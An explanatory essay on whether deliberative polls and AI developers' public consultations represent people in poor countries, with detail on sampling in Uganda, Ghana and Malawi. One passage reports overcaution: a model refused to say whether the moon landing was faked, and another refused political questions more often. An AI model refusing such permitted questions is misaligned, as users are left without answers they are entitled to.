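# Can public deliberation represent people outside rich democracies when it sets AI values?

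## Deliberative polls and their use in setting AI values

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of a population about an issue, give the same people balanced information and time to discuss it in moderated groups, and then survey them again confidentially. James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Its subjects have ranged from Korean unification to the running of a football stadium in Poznań, and the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

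Some AI developers now use deliberative polls, or similar but cheaper methods, for value elicitation, which means collecting people's views on how an AI model should behave, for use in training or instructing it. Most of the people they have asked live in wealthy countries, but the models have users nearly everywhere. Polls on subjects other than AI, such as landslides in Uganda and sanitation in Ghana, provide much of the evidence on whether the method would also work among people with little schooling or under a government that does not welcome criticism.

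### Why a developer would ask, and what happens to the answers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, learns first from a huge amount of text and then from further training that shapes how it answers. Someone has to decide what the further training should reward, such as whether the model should argue one side of a political dispute when a user wants it to, or write erotica for adults. Making the model more capable does not settle these questions, because people do not agree on a right answer where values conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts such questions with mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is a right answer to find.

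Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how a small number of AI developers currently set most of AI's values, with little opportunity for public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) adds that defaults are powerful even when users can customise a model. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic, argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that a technology that changes how masses of people work and communicate should take public input. All three organisations ran consultations, and a company has other reasons to want its rules to look like the public's, but the argument for public input can be judged separately from those motives.

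One of the two ways opinions can reach a model is through written principles. Organisers condense the opinions into a list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. During training, the model drafts answers, a model judges which draft fits a rule better, and the system is adjusted to produce answers more like the chosen drafts. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, similarly described values as giving a model a way to evaluate its own outputs.

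The other route uses preference data and does not require written rules. People rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings, then tunes the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

In 2025, OpenAI used public input to propose changes to its Model Spec, the company's public document on intended model behaviour. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec and focused on the biggest disagreements. Researchers, and separately a reasoning model, turned these into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Adopted changes may take time to show in a product because, as OpenAI acknowledges, training can lag behind the document and a model can generalise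 from its training in unintended ways.

Deliberation improves only the opinion itself, not the many steps between that opinion and a chatbot's answer. Better opinions can still matter a good deal. OpenAI lists among its project's weaknesses that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. Someone could approve of erotic content without having thought about children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI concluded that it needs methods with more context and more time for deliberation.

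### How a deliberative poll works

For example, a developer might want to know whether a chatbot should suggest a treatment to a user who describes symptoms, or only tell the user to see a doctor.

The organisers first draw a random sample from a census list or the closest available substitute. The people who come form a mini-public, a small group chosen by lottery to represent a larger population in a discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab puts the low end of the typical size at about 200 people and reports 466 for an American event in 1996.

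Interviewers ask the sample the poll's questions before the event. This first survey records what people think when they have had no particular reason to consider the issue, as is the case for most people on most public questions. Political scientists call this "rational ignorance", because one person's opinion has so little effect that studying the issue is hardly worth the effort. The survey also includes people who then don't attend, so researchers can check whether those who do attend are different. Fishkin and Luskin describe a version in which participants answer another questionnaire on arrival.

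Participants then receive a briefing that makes the case for each option. On the medical question, it might say that the nearest clinic can be a day's journey away, but also that a chatbot cannot examine anyone and that the wrong drug can kill. An advisory committee with members from different sides usually vets the briefing, because whoever writes it strongly influences what follows.

Participants hold their discussions in small groups. Each group has a facilitator, also called a moderator, whose job is to keep the conversation going and bring in quieter members without hinting at a personal view. The groups also agree on questions for a plenary session, where experts who disagree answer them in front of everyone. Small groups and plenaries may alternate over a weekend.

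At the end, each participant answers the original questions again, alone and in confidence. Participants do not have to defend their answers to the group, and the group issues no statement. The survey records considered opinion, which is what a person thinks after hearing information and arguments on several sides. Some polls also survey a control group at the same times, made up of people who do not take part in the deliberation, to show how opinions would have changed anyway.

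More familiar ways of consulting people don't quite do this. An ordinary poll can have an equally good sample, but it collects people's impressions of headlines. A focus group allows discussion but is too small to represent anyone beyond its members, and researchers use it mainly to learn how people frame an issue. An open public meeting draws people who feel strongly or whom an interested party has mobilised. *Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019), an account of Ghana's first deliberative poll, cites a World Bank evaluation that found open participation in development projects prone to capture by vested interests and to turning into complaint sessions.

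Deliberative polls most closely resemble citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, which also choose members by lot and give them time and evidence, but require them to agree on recommendations. A citizens' jury usually has a couple of dozen members (Fishkin and Mansbridge, 2017, *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*). Advocates of deliberative polling argue that the need to agree puts pressure on dissenters, and that a confidential survey removes this pressure. However, members of an assembly can write a recommendation that nobody had thought of beforehand, while participants in a deliberative poll can only rate the options on the questionnaire. A developer who uses a poll therefore gets percentages only for the questions it chose to ask.

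### What the result is supposed to show

Chirawurah and colleagues describe the result of a deliberative poll as evidence of "what the people would think under good conditions for thinking about the issue". This may differ from what they think now. *Deliberative Polling*, by Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, makes the slightly more modest claim that results are a guide to what the whole population would think if it had a similar chance to deliberate.

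The inference holds only if the sample resembles the population and the discussion is run well enough that any change in participants' views comes from information and argument. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. A well-run discussion of the medical chatbot among 200 university graduates shows only what graduates think after such a discussion. If a perfect cross-section of a district meets but the local chief tells everyone which answer is right, the result reflects the chief's opinion.

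A developer who follows considered opinion may also end up with a model that most users, who never deliberated, would not have chosen. The political theorist Cristina Lafont, a contributor to the collection that Fishkin and Mansbridge edited, asks how the conclusions of mini-publics in general connect with the vast majority who took no part. One defence of following considered opinion is that people want their doctor to act on what they would want if they understood the diagnosis. But patients can ask questions and refuse, and it is less clear that chatbot users can.

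Nobody can sit a whole population down to deliberate, so nobody can test the claim directly. Researchers check the conditions instead. Chirawurah and colleagues judged the Ghana poll by nine criteria, which come to this in plain words:

1. The participants match the population in traits such as sex, age, education and place (demographic representativeness).
2. They match it in their opinions before discussion begins (attitudinal representativeness). A sample with the right number of women and farmers can still be missing the opponents of a policy.
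3. The sample is large enough to check that match, and to tell a real change of opinion from chance.
4. Participants have a proper opportunity to weigh evidence and arguments for and against each proposal.
5. They know more at the end than at the start, as factual questions in both surveys can show.
6. Researchers can measure changes of opinion person by person. Opinions do not have to change, though if they never did, an ordinary poll would be cheaper.
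7. The more advantaged participants do not dominate.
8. The final judgments have reasons behind them that an outsider can identify.
9. The event takes place where someone is likely to act on the results.

Measuring how deliberation changes opinions takes many participants. Suppose the changes in people's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points. The uncertainty in the average change shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points either way with 12 participants and about 0.3 with 200. A deliberative poll of 200 people could therefore detect an average shift of half a point, which a jury of 12 could not distinguish from chance.

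The criteria don't specify how much people must learn or how closely a sample must match the census. It also matters who applies them. Fishkin co-authored the Ghana study, and according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, he has directed or advised every deliberative poll it knows of. His involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes experiments by outsiders especially valuable, even if there are few of them.

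### Three meanings of "representative"

When a developer says it consulted a representative group, "representative" can refer to who attended, who was heard, or whose informed views the result matches.

The criteria on demographics, prior opinions and sample size cover who takes part, which depends on recruitment. This is the easiest of the three to document, because it only requires comparing the participants with census and survey data.

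People can be represented in a group and still go unheard. A group may include the right share of women without schooling, but they may say nothing for two days, or speak and get no response. The criterion on domination partly addresses this. Domination here means a shift in a group's average opinion toward the view its advantaged members held at the start.

The hardest thing to establish is whose informed views the result matches, and the claim about what people would think if they were informed depends on it. Even if everyone attends and speaks, the group may reach a conclusion that its neighbours would reject if they knew the relevant facts, because the briefing left out something that matters locally. The criteria on balanced argument, knowledge and reasons are relevant but don't settle the question. A quota of participants from each country is the easiest step for a developer to arrange,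 but it helps only with who attends.

### The objection that deliberation is for the educated

Critics have long doubted that ordinary people can do what the method requires. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whom Chirawurah and colleagues quote, called deliberative democracy "the democracy of elite intellectuals". In 1999 he expected it to work, if anywhere, in parlours and at small academic conferences.

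*Reconstructing the Concept of Democratic Deliberation* (Rosenberg 2004) supports this doubt with evidence from psychology. Deliberative theorists assume that normal adults can reason logically, take another person's perspective and reflect on their own assumptions, and can do so about equally well. Rosenberg cites research in which people rely on mental shortcuts, bend new information to fit what they already believe, and struggle in groups to consider anyone else's position fairly. He is sympathetic to deliberation, and his criticism applies to people in general, not the poor in particular.

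Lynn Sanders's article "Against Deliberation" (1997) is about power more than ability. Sanders argues that some people are better at putting arguments in the calm, impersonal form that counts as reasonable, and that they tend to be people who already have advantages. Others may go unheard however good their arguments are. As quoted by Levine, a scholar of civic life, Sanders writes that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". Levine adds that he and a colleague found many activists from the Global South who felt these concerns acutely. But he also points out that powerful people often prefer not to give reasons at all, while their subjects demand them, which matters under authoritarian governments.

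Defenders reply that the result depends on the setting. Bächtiger and Beste argue that citizens can deliberate when institutions are appropriate, and Alice Siu, in the same collection, reports that small groups in five American polls moved toward their more privileged members' views only about half the time. *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical* (Fishkin 2025) makes the general case with examples from countries as different as Mongolia and South Korea. The American results do not show what would happen in a village where few people can read the briefing. Chirawurah and colleagues themselves expect the danger to be greater in developing countries, where less educated people have fewer independent sources of information and may defer to people of higher status.

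Testing each critic's objection requires different evidence. If Hardin is right, people with little schooling should learn next to nothing from a briefing and have no identifiable reasons for their final answers. If Rosenberg is right, participants everywhere should have trouble, and a Ugandan farmer would be less of a special case than people in the debate tend to assume. Sanders's objection is the hardest to test because a group can move away from its advantaged members' opinions and still have ignored someone. Surveys alone cannot detect this, so researchers also need a record of who spoke and whether anybody took up what they said.

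## Whose views AI developers have collected so far

In the main consultations, AI developers have mostly asked people in rich countries, and few of those people discussed the question with anyone before answering. The best-documented projects asked Americans or Britons, or used online panels, which are pools of people who sign up to take surveys for pay. The Global Dialogues, a series of online sessions, come closest to an exception. They recruit by region in proportion to world population, but very few participants live in the countryside. Meta's forums, which used deliberative polling about AI in countries such as India and Nigeria, are the most similar to the method described in the previous section.

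### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. They used a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not let them match for race.

The organisers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and in a country where fewer people have come across a chatbot, the same filter could exclude most of the population.

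Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Polis doesn't allow replies, so participants could not discuss the statements directly. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The organisers provided 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by principles that Anthropic already used. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

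The organisers turned these into principles in four steps:

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. "The AI should report illegal activity" went because changing a constitution cannot give a model that ability.
2. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and gave each statement a score for agreement across both groups.
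3. The organisers split the statements into separate ideas and kept the highest-scoring 95, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 ideas.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The second step scores each statement by group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller scores only 0.38, although about three quarters of all participants would agree with it.

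*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because the formula lets either group block a statement. But the formula protects only minorities large enough to form their own opinion group. With two groups, a religious minority making up 2% of the sample would have almost no effect on the score, and people outside the sample have none.

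Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles, and the other used the "standard" constitution that Anthropic was using for its chatbot, Claude. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than to avoid.

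The two models scored about the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harm, but the paper labels the harm score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

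When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political questions, though, the public model seems to have refused more often. As a result, its answers matched Americans' opinions less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. A model can therefore follow rules that a public chose and still match that public's opinions less closely than a standard model does.

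The organisers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They acknowledge that the sample was not globally representative. They recommend more education, more time for deliberation and changes to the language and presentation for communities with little experience of AI, but did not test these measures.

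Some of the public's input reached a product, as Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 describes a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this project. But the company has since changed the kind of document it trains on. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that it was moving away from a simple list of principles. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the new constitution places Anthropic above operators and users, and that such a thorough document leaves less room for public argument. The change also creates a practical difficulty, because organisers can assemble a list of short rules from votes, but it is much less obvious how they would assemble a long explanation of how a model should think.

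### Anthropic's later interviews and survey

Anthropic's more recent consultations are far bigger, but they are mostly about people's hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a week in December 2025 when the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked follow-up questions, which let people say more than a ballot would, but it did not brief them or put them in touch with one another.

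This sample is less global than its number of countries suggests. By Anthropic's rounded counts, about 40,000 participants, or half, came from North America, Western Europe and Oceania. About 2,000, or 2.5%, came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's people. All participants were Claude users who chose to take part. Those in lower- and middle-income countries were more optimistic about AI, and Anthropic suggests that early adopters there may be unusually keen on new technology. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what a typical Nigerian thinks of AI, let alone one who has never used it. Anthropic states that insights from its interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but it does not tie them to particular rules.

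Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people, all in the United States or Puerto Rico, to reach people who do not use AI. It recruited them from the polling company YouGov's panel, with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Anthropic plans to expand the survey abroad.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to develop methods for collecting public views. *Democratic inputs to AI* asked each team to try its method on at least 500 participants and publish a report. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants received $100,000 each. McKay reported in *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say* that the teams had members across 12 countries, but that figure covers the people who designed the consultations, not the people they consulted. In a presentation on this work, OpenAI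 named recruitment across the digital divide as a challenge for the teams.

OpenAI then ran its own studies. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilots with around 1,000 people. The 2025 exercise on the Model Spec was about the same size, and its participants lived in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, but the sample also included people in Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to be able to read English, which in India or Kenya favours people with more schooling.

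Each participant judged between 5 and 20 prompts, without discussion. OpenAI found that their rankings agreed with those of the model applying the Model Spec about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

I would not read the 80% as showing that most of the world agrees with OpenAI's rules.

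The ranking model had learned from human preference data, and OpenAI chose the prompts. An average across a sample that is one-third American can also hide much lower agreement in a particular country. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its proposed changes matched what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a dataset that pairs contested prompts with crowdsourced criteria for judging the answers. Developers can use it to see which answers people preferred and why. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists this line of work, which the company calls collective alignment, among the feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

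### The Habermas Machine and PRISM

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in *Science* in 2024, comes closer to deliberation. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. The members criticise the draft and the model revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The researchers repeated the result in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British population.

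The experiments all took place in the United Kingdom, and the questions were about social and political issues, not chatbots. They therefore tested a way to find agreement and did not give a developer any values to train on. Participants never addressed one another directly, so it is unclear whether the method would suit people who are more comfortable speaking than writing.

PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) is a dataset that researchers and developers can use as they like. Its 1,500 participants, from an online panel, chatted with various language models, almost entirely in English, and rated the answers. They came from 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% were white and over 40% came from the United States and United Kingdom. That leaves at most 900 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 each. Newer datasets such as Community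 Alignment and PLURAL try to correct this skew.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* sets out a plan for regular public input from around the world, for AI companies and governments to use. Participants come from Prolific, an online panel company, and meet on Remesh, a platform where people write answers and vote on one another's. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study for Prolific, describes 30-minute sessions in seven languages, with automatic translation. Participants interact more than in most of these projects, but half an hour leaves little time to study a briefing or debate an issue.

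Prolific sets quotas by region, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should too. In regions where it has few panel members, people from any country in the region can fill the quota on a first-come, first-served basis. People from the African countries with the most panel members could therefore fill Africa's quota.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries, and calls the sample globally representative. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, also from the Project, describes an eighth round, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they want from AI. Banks writes that AI labs use the data to test whether models match public values, but does not name a lab or a change to a model.

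| Project | People | Recruitment | Where they lived | Language | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 | Survey company, matched to the population on four traits | United States | English | Voted on statements and wrote their own |
| Habermas Machine (2024) | 5,734 | Online, plus a representative citizens' assembly | United Kingdom | English | Exchanged written opinions through an AI mediator |
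| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Online panel | 75 countries, over 40% from the US and UK | Almost entirely English | Chatted with models and rated answers |
| OpenAI's Model Spec input (2025) | About 1,000 | English readers only | 19 countries, about a third in the US | English prompts, explanations in any language | Ranked answers |
| Global Dialogues (2025) | About 1,000 per round | Online panel with regional quotas | Roughly 50 to 70 countries per round | Seven languages | Wrote answers and voted on others' |
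| Anthropic's interviews (2025) | 80,508 | Open invitation to Claude users | 159 countries, about half in North America, Western Europe and Oceania | 70 languages | Answered an AI interviewer |

### Reaching many countries and sampling a population

Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked how closely the first seven Global Dialogues matched the world's population. Hadfield works with the Collective Intelligence Project, so this is close to a self-audit, and the results are not flattering. The index compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q:

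GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to come from other groups to match perfectly. The Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. They averaged 0.42 for country combined with urban or rural residence, although a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could reach 0.95.

The regional quotas largely fixed the balance between continents, but not between urban and rural residents. The scores for urban or rural residence alone were about 0.63, which, with just two categories, means the rural share was about 37 percentage points too low. Around 45% of the world's people lived in rural areas in 2018, the year of the benchmark, so roughly 8% of participants did.

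Researchers can partly correct for having too few rural respondents by giving each rural answer more weight, but then a small number of people have a large influence on the result. Hadfield calculates that after weighting by country and urban or rural residence, a round of about 1,075 people is as precise as a random sample of about 96, so the margin of error on a percentage grows from about 3 points to about 10. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no members in the sample.

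Surveys that use random samples are weaker on country coverage. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes, covers fewer countries in each wave than the Global Dialogues, so it scores worse on Hadfield's index. But it draws random samples within those countries, and after weighting by country, gender and age, its waves have an average effective sample size of about 5,700 people, against 189 for the Global Dialogues. Afrobarometer, which interviewed 53,444 people in 39 countries, has an effective sample size of about 16,000 for the region it covers.

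For a deliberation, random sampling matters more than the number of countries. Hadfield's index measures how well a sample matches a population's demographics, but not its attitudes. A Kenyan farmer who has joined an online panel has internet access and probably an interest in technology, and may well think differently about AI from a neighbouring farmer who hasn't joined. Some countries have very few panel members. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge their models, but had to leave out Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

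General surveys also reach people whom AI consultations exclude. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, using 24 national samples, including those from Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Interviewers can record that a person has not heard of AI. Of 40,960 respondents, 7,157 (17%) gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer, a figure that also includes people who did not know, did not answer or did not get the question. Collective Constitutional AI would have screened out many of these people. But the survey collects only first impressions, and nobody has yet combined a sample like this with a deliberation on that scale.

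### The values models express by default

Unrepresentative consultations matter more because the evidence suggests that models do not already reflect a wide range of values, and that a country's developers do not necessarily produce models that match local opinion. Earlier studies, mostly of American models, found that the models answered values questionnaires similarly to people in Western countries. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of Chinese models.

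Researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires. One asks how much people care about moral concerns such as equality, loyalty and authority. The other, from the World Values Survey, asks whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers then compared the pattern of each model's answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, using a similarity score where 1 means identical patterns.

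All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the skew only slightly.

The moral questionnaire is the weaker half of the evidence, because even the average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Still, all 20 models leaned toward Americans substantially more than those averages did. The study also left out questions about security and political regimes, for which it had no Chinese responses. The Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values, and one would most expect that requirement to affect answers to these questions. The newest models tested date from 2025,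 so current ones may differ.

Models built for particular regions seem to have the same skew, since Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found them fluent in the local language but still American in their values. None of these studies establishes where the skew comes from, and the text that models learn from may matter more than any consultation. A developer that consulted a perfectly representative sample of Ugandans would still start from a model that leans American, and would have to test whether the model's answers had changed.

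## Recruiting a representative sample in poor areas

A developer that wanted a random sample of Ugandan farmers could use an existing method to recruit one. Between 2014 and 2017, a network of African universities held deliberative polls in two rural districts of Uganda, a city in northern Ghana and a flood-prone district of Malawi. Fishkin's lab at Stanford helped, and USAID, the American government's aid agency, funded them. Interviewers visited people at home, and about 85% or more of those they invited came for two full days. But in Uganda and Malawi they recruited too many men, and the usual check on a sample could not have detected the imbalance.

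### Four polls in three countries

The Ugandan polls took place in 2014 in Bududa and Butaleja, two districts near Mount Elgon. Each has about 200,000 people, most of them subsistence farmers, and floods and rock slides periodically force families to leave (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017, *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa*). The region has about 950 people per square kilometre, nearly five times the Ugandan average, so spare land is scarce. Participants discussed resettlement, land management and population pressure.

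Pollsters elsewhere often start from a voter list, a census or randomly generated phone numbers. In rural Uganda the lists were flawed and phone coverage was unreliable, so interviewers went to randomly selected households, asked who lived there and picked one person at random. They asked the questions aloud so that nobody had to be able to read, and this took 35 to 40 minutes. About two thirds of the participants in each district had no schooling beyond primary level, and almost nine in ten were farmers. By comparison, about 8% of participants in the Global Dialogues lived in rural areas.

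Tamale, the main city of northern Ghana, had about 460,000 people in 2010 and was growing faster than its water supply and sanitation. For the poll there in January 2015, Chirawurah and colleagues split a household roster from the Ghana Statistical Service into parts and drew households at random from each, so that every part was included. They then drew individuals at random from those households. The poll had no control group, but Chirawurah and colleagues think outside events are unlikely to have changed people's opinions on such specific proposals about water, hygiene and food.

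The Malawi poll, in June 2017, took place in Nsanje, the poorest of the country's 28 districts. The lowland area of Nyachikadza floods often, and its residents then take refuge in the neighbouring upland area, Ndamera. In 1997 the government barred people from living in Nyachikadza. Many refused to leave, and the government kept social services out to put pressure on them. *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* (2022) describes how the team chose participants in four stages:

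1. They picked the two areas deliberately, as the worst affected in the district.
2. They drew 5 of the lowland's 9 group villages at random, and 7 of the 14 upland ones that border it. A group village is a cluster of villages that forms one administrative unit.
3. They drew 40 households at random from each group village.
4. They listed the adults in each household and drew one.

To decide how many people they needed, the team used a standard formula:

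n = z²p(1 − p)N / [e²(N − 1) + z²p(1 − p)]

Here N is the population, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The team set p, the share of people who give a particular answer, at 0.5 because that value requires the largest sample. With a margin of 7 percentage points, the team needed a sample of 192 from the 8,370 people in the upland villages and 187 from the 4,157 in the lowland ones. Population size has little effect on these numbers, since a district of 200,000 would need 196. The team aimed for 240 people in each area to allow for dropouts.

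The formula understates the margin of error for this design because it assumes a simple random draw from the whole population. Neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so 40 people from one group village provide less information than 40 from all over the district. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ is how alike people within a cluster are. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 3, so 240 people would be worth about 80 independent ones and the margin of error would be about 11 points instead of 6. Visiting more villages and interviewing fewer people in each would reduce the error but require more travel.

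Samples of about the same size let the team compare the two areas. But the 2018 census counted 7,643 people in the lowland and 33,679 in the upland. An unweighted average of all participants therefore gives lowland residents about half the influence, though they are less than a fifth of the population.

### Why so many people came

The figures for Malawi in the table come from ResilientAfrica Network's *State of African Resilience Report 2017* (2017), the organisers' own account.

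| Poll | First interviews | Refusals | Completed both days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa, Uganda | 210 | 11 | 201 | 91% (201 of 221) |
| Butaleja, Uganda | 232 | 11 | 217 | 89% (217 of 243) |
| Tamale, Ghana | 243 | 2 | 208 | 85% (208 of 245) |
| Nsanje, Malawi | 484 | Not given | 480 | 99% (480 of 484) |

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the Ugandan turnout to support from community leaders and local authorities, a topic that mattered to residents, and payment. Participants received about $7 a day plus transport costs. At that rate, two days' pay for all 201 participants in Bududa comes to about $2,800, probably a small part of the budget compared with the cost of interviewers, transport and moderators.

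Few people in Malawi refuse an interviewer at the door. In a national opinion survey in late 2019, only 0.4% did. These polls are unusual because people then gave up two days of their time.

They might not do so for a discussion of chatbots. A rock slide can bury a person's house, while someone who has never used a language model has much less reason to spend a weekend discussing how it should behave. Attendance can also be far lower in a city. In Kampala, Uganda's capital, 55% of those invited to a deliberation came. A developer could pay participants more to make up for a lack of interest.

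Leaders' support is harder to replace, but it is also risky, because a chief who urges people to attend may have a favourite answer, and villagers may feel that they cannot refuse. In Nsanje, the government wanted the lowland residents to move, and the advisory group included government departments and local political leaders. This is not evidence of coercion, but turnout alone doesn't show whether people attended because they wanted to or because they felt they had to.

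The Malawi figures also need more care than the others because the sources disagree. According to ResilientAfrica Network, all 254 people in the lowland sample and 226 of the 230 in the upland sample attended. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling® in Nsanje District, Southern Malawi* (2022), an online database entry that reproduces the organisers' text, calls this the highest recruitment rate of any deliberative poll in the world. But *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* reports 480 people at the first interview and 468 at the end, or 97.5%. Ahuja's Stanford master's project, *Examining Distortions in Malawi's First Deliberative Poll*, instead reports 230 interviewees in each area.

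Attendance was very high by either of the first two counts. However, interviewers asked people at the first interview to confirm that they could attend, and the organisers do not report how many could not or would not. If interviewers left such people out of the sample, the real response rate was below 99%. The lowland sample also seems to have included six people who asked to join and whom the team felt it could not ethically turn away. Six volunteers among some 250 people make little difference, but a team that accepted everyone who asked would soon have a self-selected group instead of a representative sample.

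The Ugandan and Ghanaian rates may also be slightly too high. Their totals include only interviews and refusals, with no entry for people whom interviewers selected but never found, such as someone working in another town for the season.

### Too many men

Fishkin and colleagues call the Ugandan samples excellent apart from "one serious distortion", the overrepresentation of men, who made up 58.7% of participants in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja.

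Interviewers drew at random from a list of each household's members, but they had to rely on whoever they met first for that list, and anyone left off it could not be selected. A man might have left out a daughter-in-law, for example, or named only the people he thought could answer questions about land.

In Butaleja, 217 people met in 15 groups, so an average group had about ten men and five women. Researchers can correct the final percentages by counting each woman's answers about one and a half times, but women would still have been outnumbered in the conversations that shaped those answers. Fishkin and colleagues argue that women's interests were still well represented, because girls' schooling was among the top priorities at the end. I find this only mildly reassuring, because men can support girls' schooling too, and a developer that wanted to know how a chatbot should answer questions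 about contraception would need to hear from women themselves.

The same fault appeared in Malawi. Ahuja found too many men overall and in 23 of the 24 discussion groups. The lowland sample seems to have included only 65 women, about a quarter of the total. According to the 2022 study of the poll, the imbalance may reflect how families cope with floods, with more men farming in the lowland. If so, the sample may be more representative than it looks. But incomplete household lists would produce the same imbalance, and the study does not test which explanation is correct.

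Part of the problem is easy to fix. In the 2019 national survey in Malawi, interviewers alternated between interviewing men and women. They listed only household members of the sex they needed, and a computer picked one. This produces equal numbers of men and women, but a woman nobody mentions to the interviewer still can't be selected.

### What a comparison with absentees can miss

In Tamale, Chirawurah and colleagues compared participants with the people who answered the first survey but stayed away. They found very few significant differences in demographics or opinions, and concluded that the sample appeared to be representative. But only 35 people stayed away, too few for the comparison to show much.

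Suppose about half of the people in Tamale supported some proposal before the event. With 208 participants and 35 absentees, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √[0.25 × (1/208 + 1/35)], or about 9 percentage points. A difference has to be almost twice that, about 18 points, to be statistically significant, so researchers would find no significant difference if 52% of participants and 35% of absentees supported the proposal. The threshold is about 26 points in Butaleja, where 15 people dropped out after the first interview, and about 33 in Bududa, where nine did.

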